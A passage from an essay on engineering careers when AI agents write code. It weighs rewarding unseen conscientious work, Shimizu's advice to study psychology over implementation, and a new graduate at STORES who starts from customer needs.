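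Pay raises a similar problem. If a company gives bonuses for good deeds that nobody sees, employees have a reason to make sure someone sees them. It could more easily pay for the results, such as a customer who stays because the software fits the way they work. The Kaminashi engineer's visits to trade fairs produced sales meetings, which a manager can count. But some valuable kindness will never appear in such figures, such as a clear error message that saves a stranger ten minutes and is then forgotten. Employers have always got this sort of work free from conscientious people, and Shimizu's argument doesn't require them to start paying for it.

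The advice to study psychology "rather than implementation" is good for people who can already program, but risky for beginners who take it as a reason not to learn. Shimizu had been making software for decades before saying that what remains is being human. A veteran who takes up psychology can still read the agent's code. A beginner who studies psychology instead of programming has the sympathy to see what the clinic's patients need but can't tell whether the new booking system is losing their appointments.

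Yet beginners needn't wait years before they think about users. In July 2026, sushichan044 (2026), a new graduate at the Japanese company STORES, described their job in *AI がコードを書く時代における新卒エンジニアの仕事風景 (2026)*. They start from customers' requests and work out why to build something, what it should be and whom it is for. That is close to Shimizu's ideal engineer, only a few months into a career. But sushichan044 had worked at STORES part-time before joining, and had started programming by the time GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding assistant, began to complete code.
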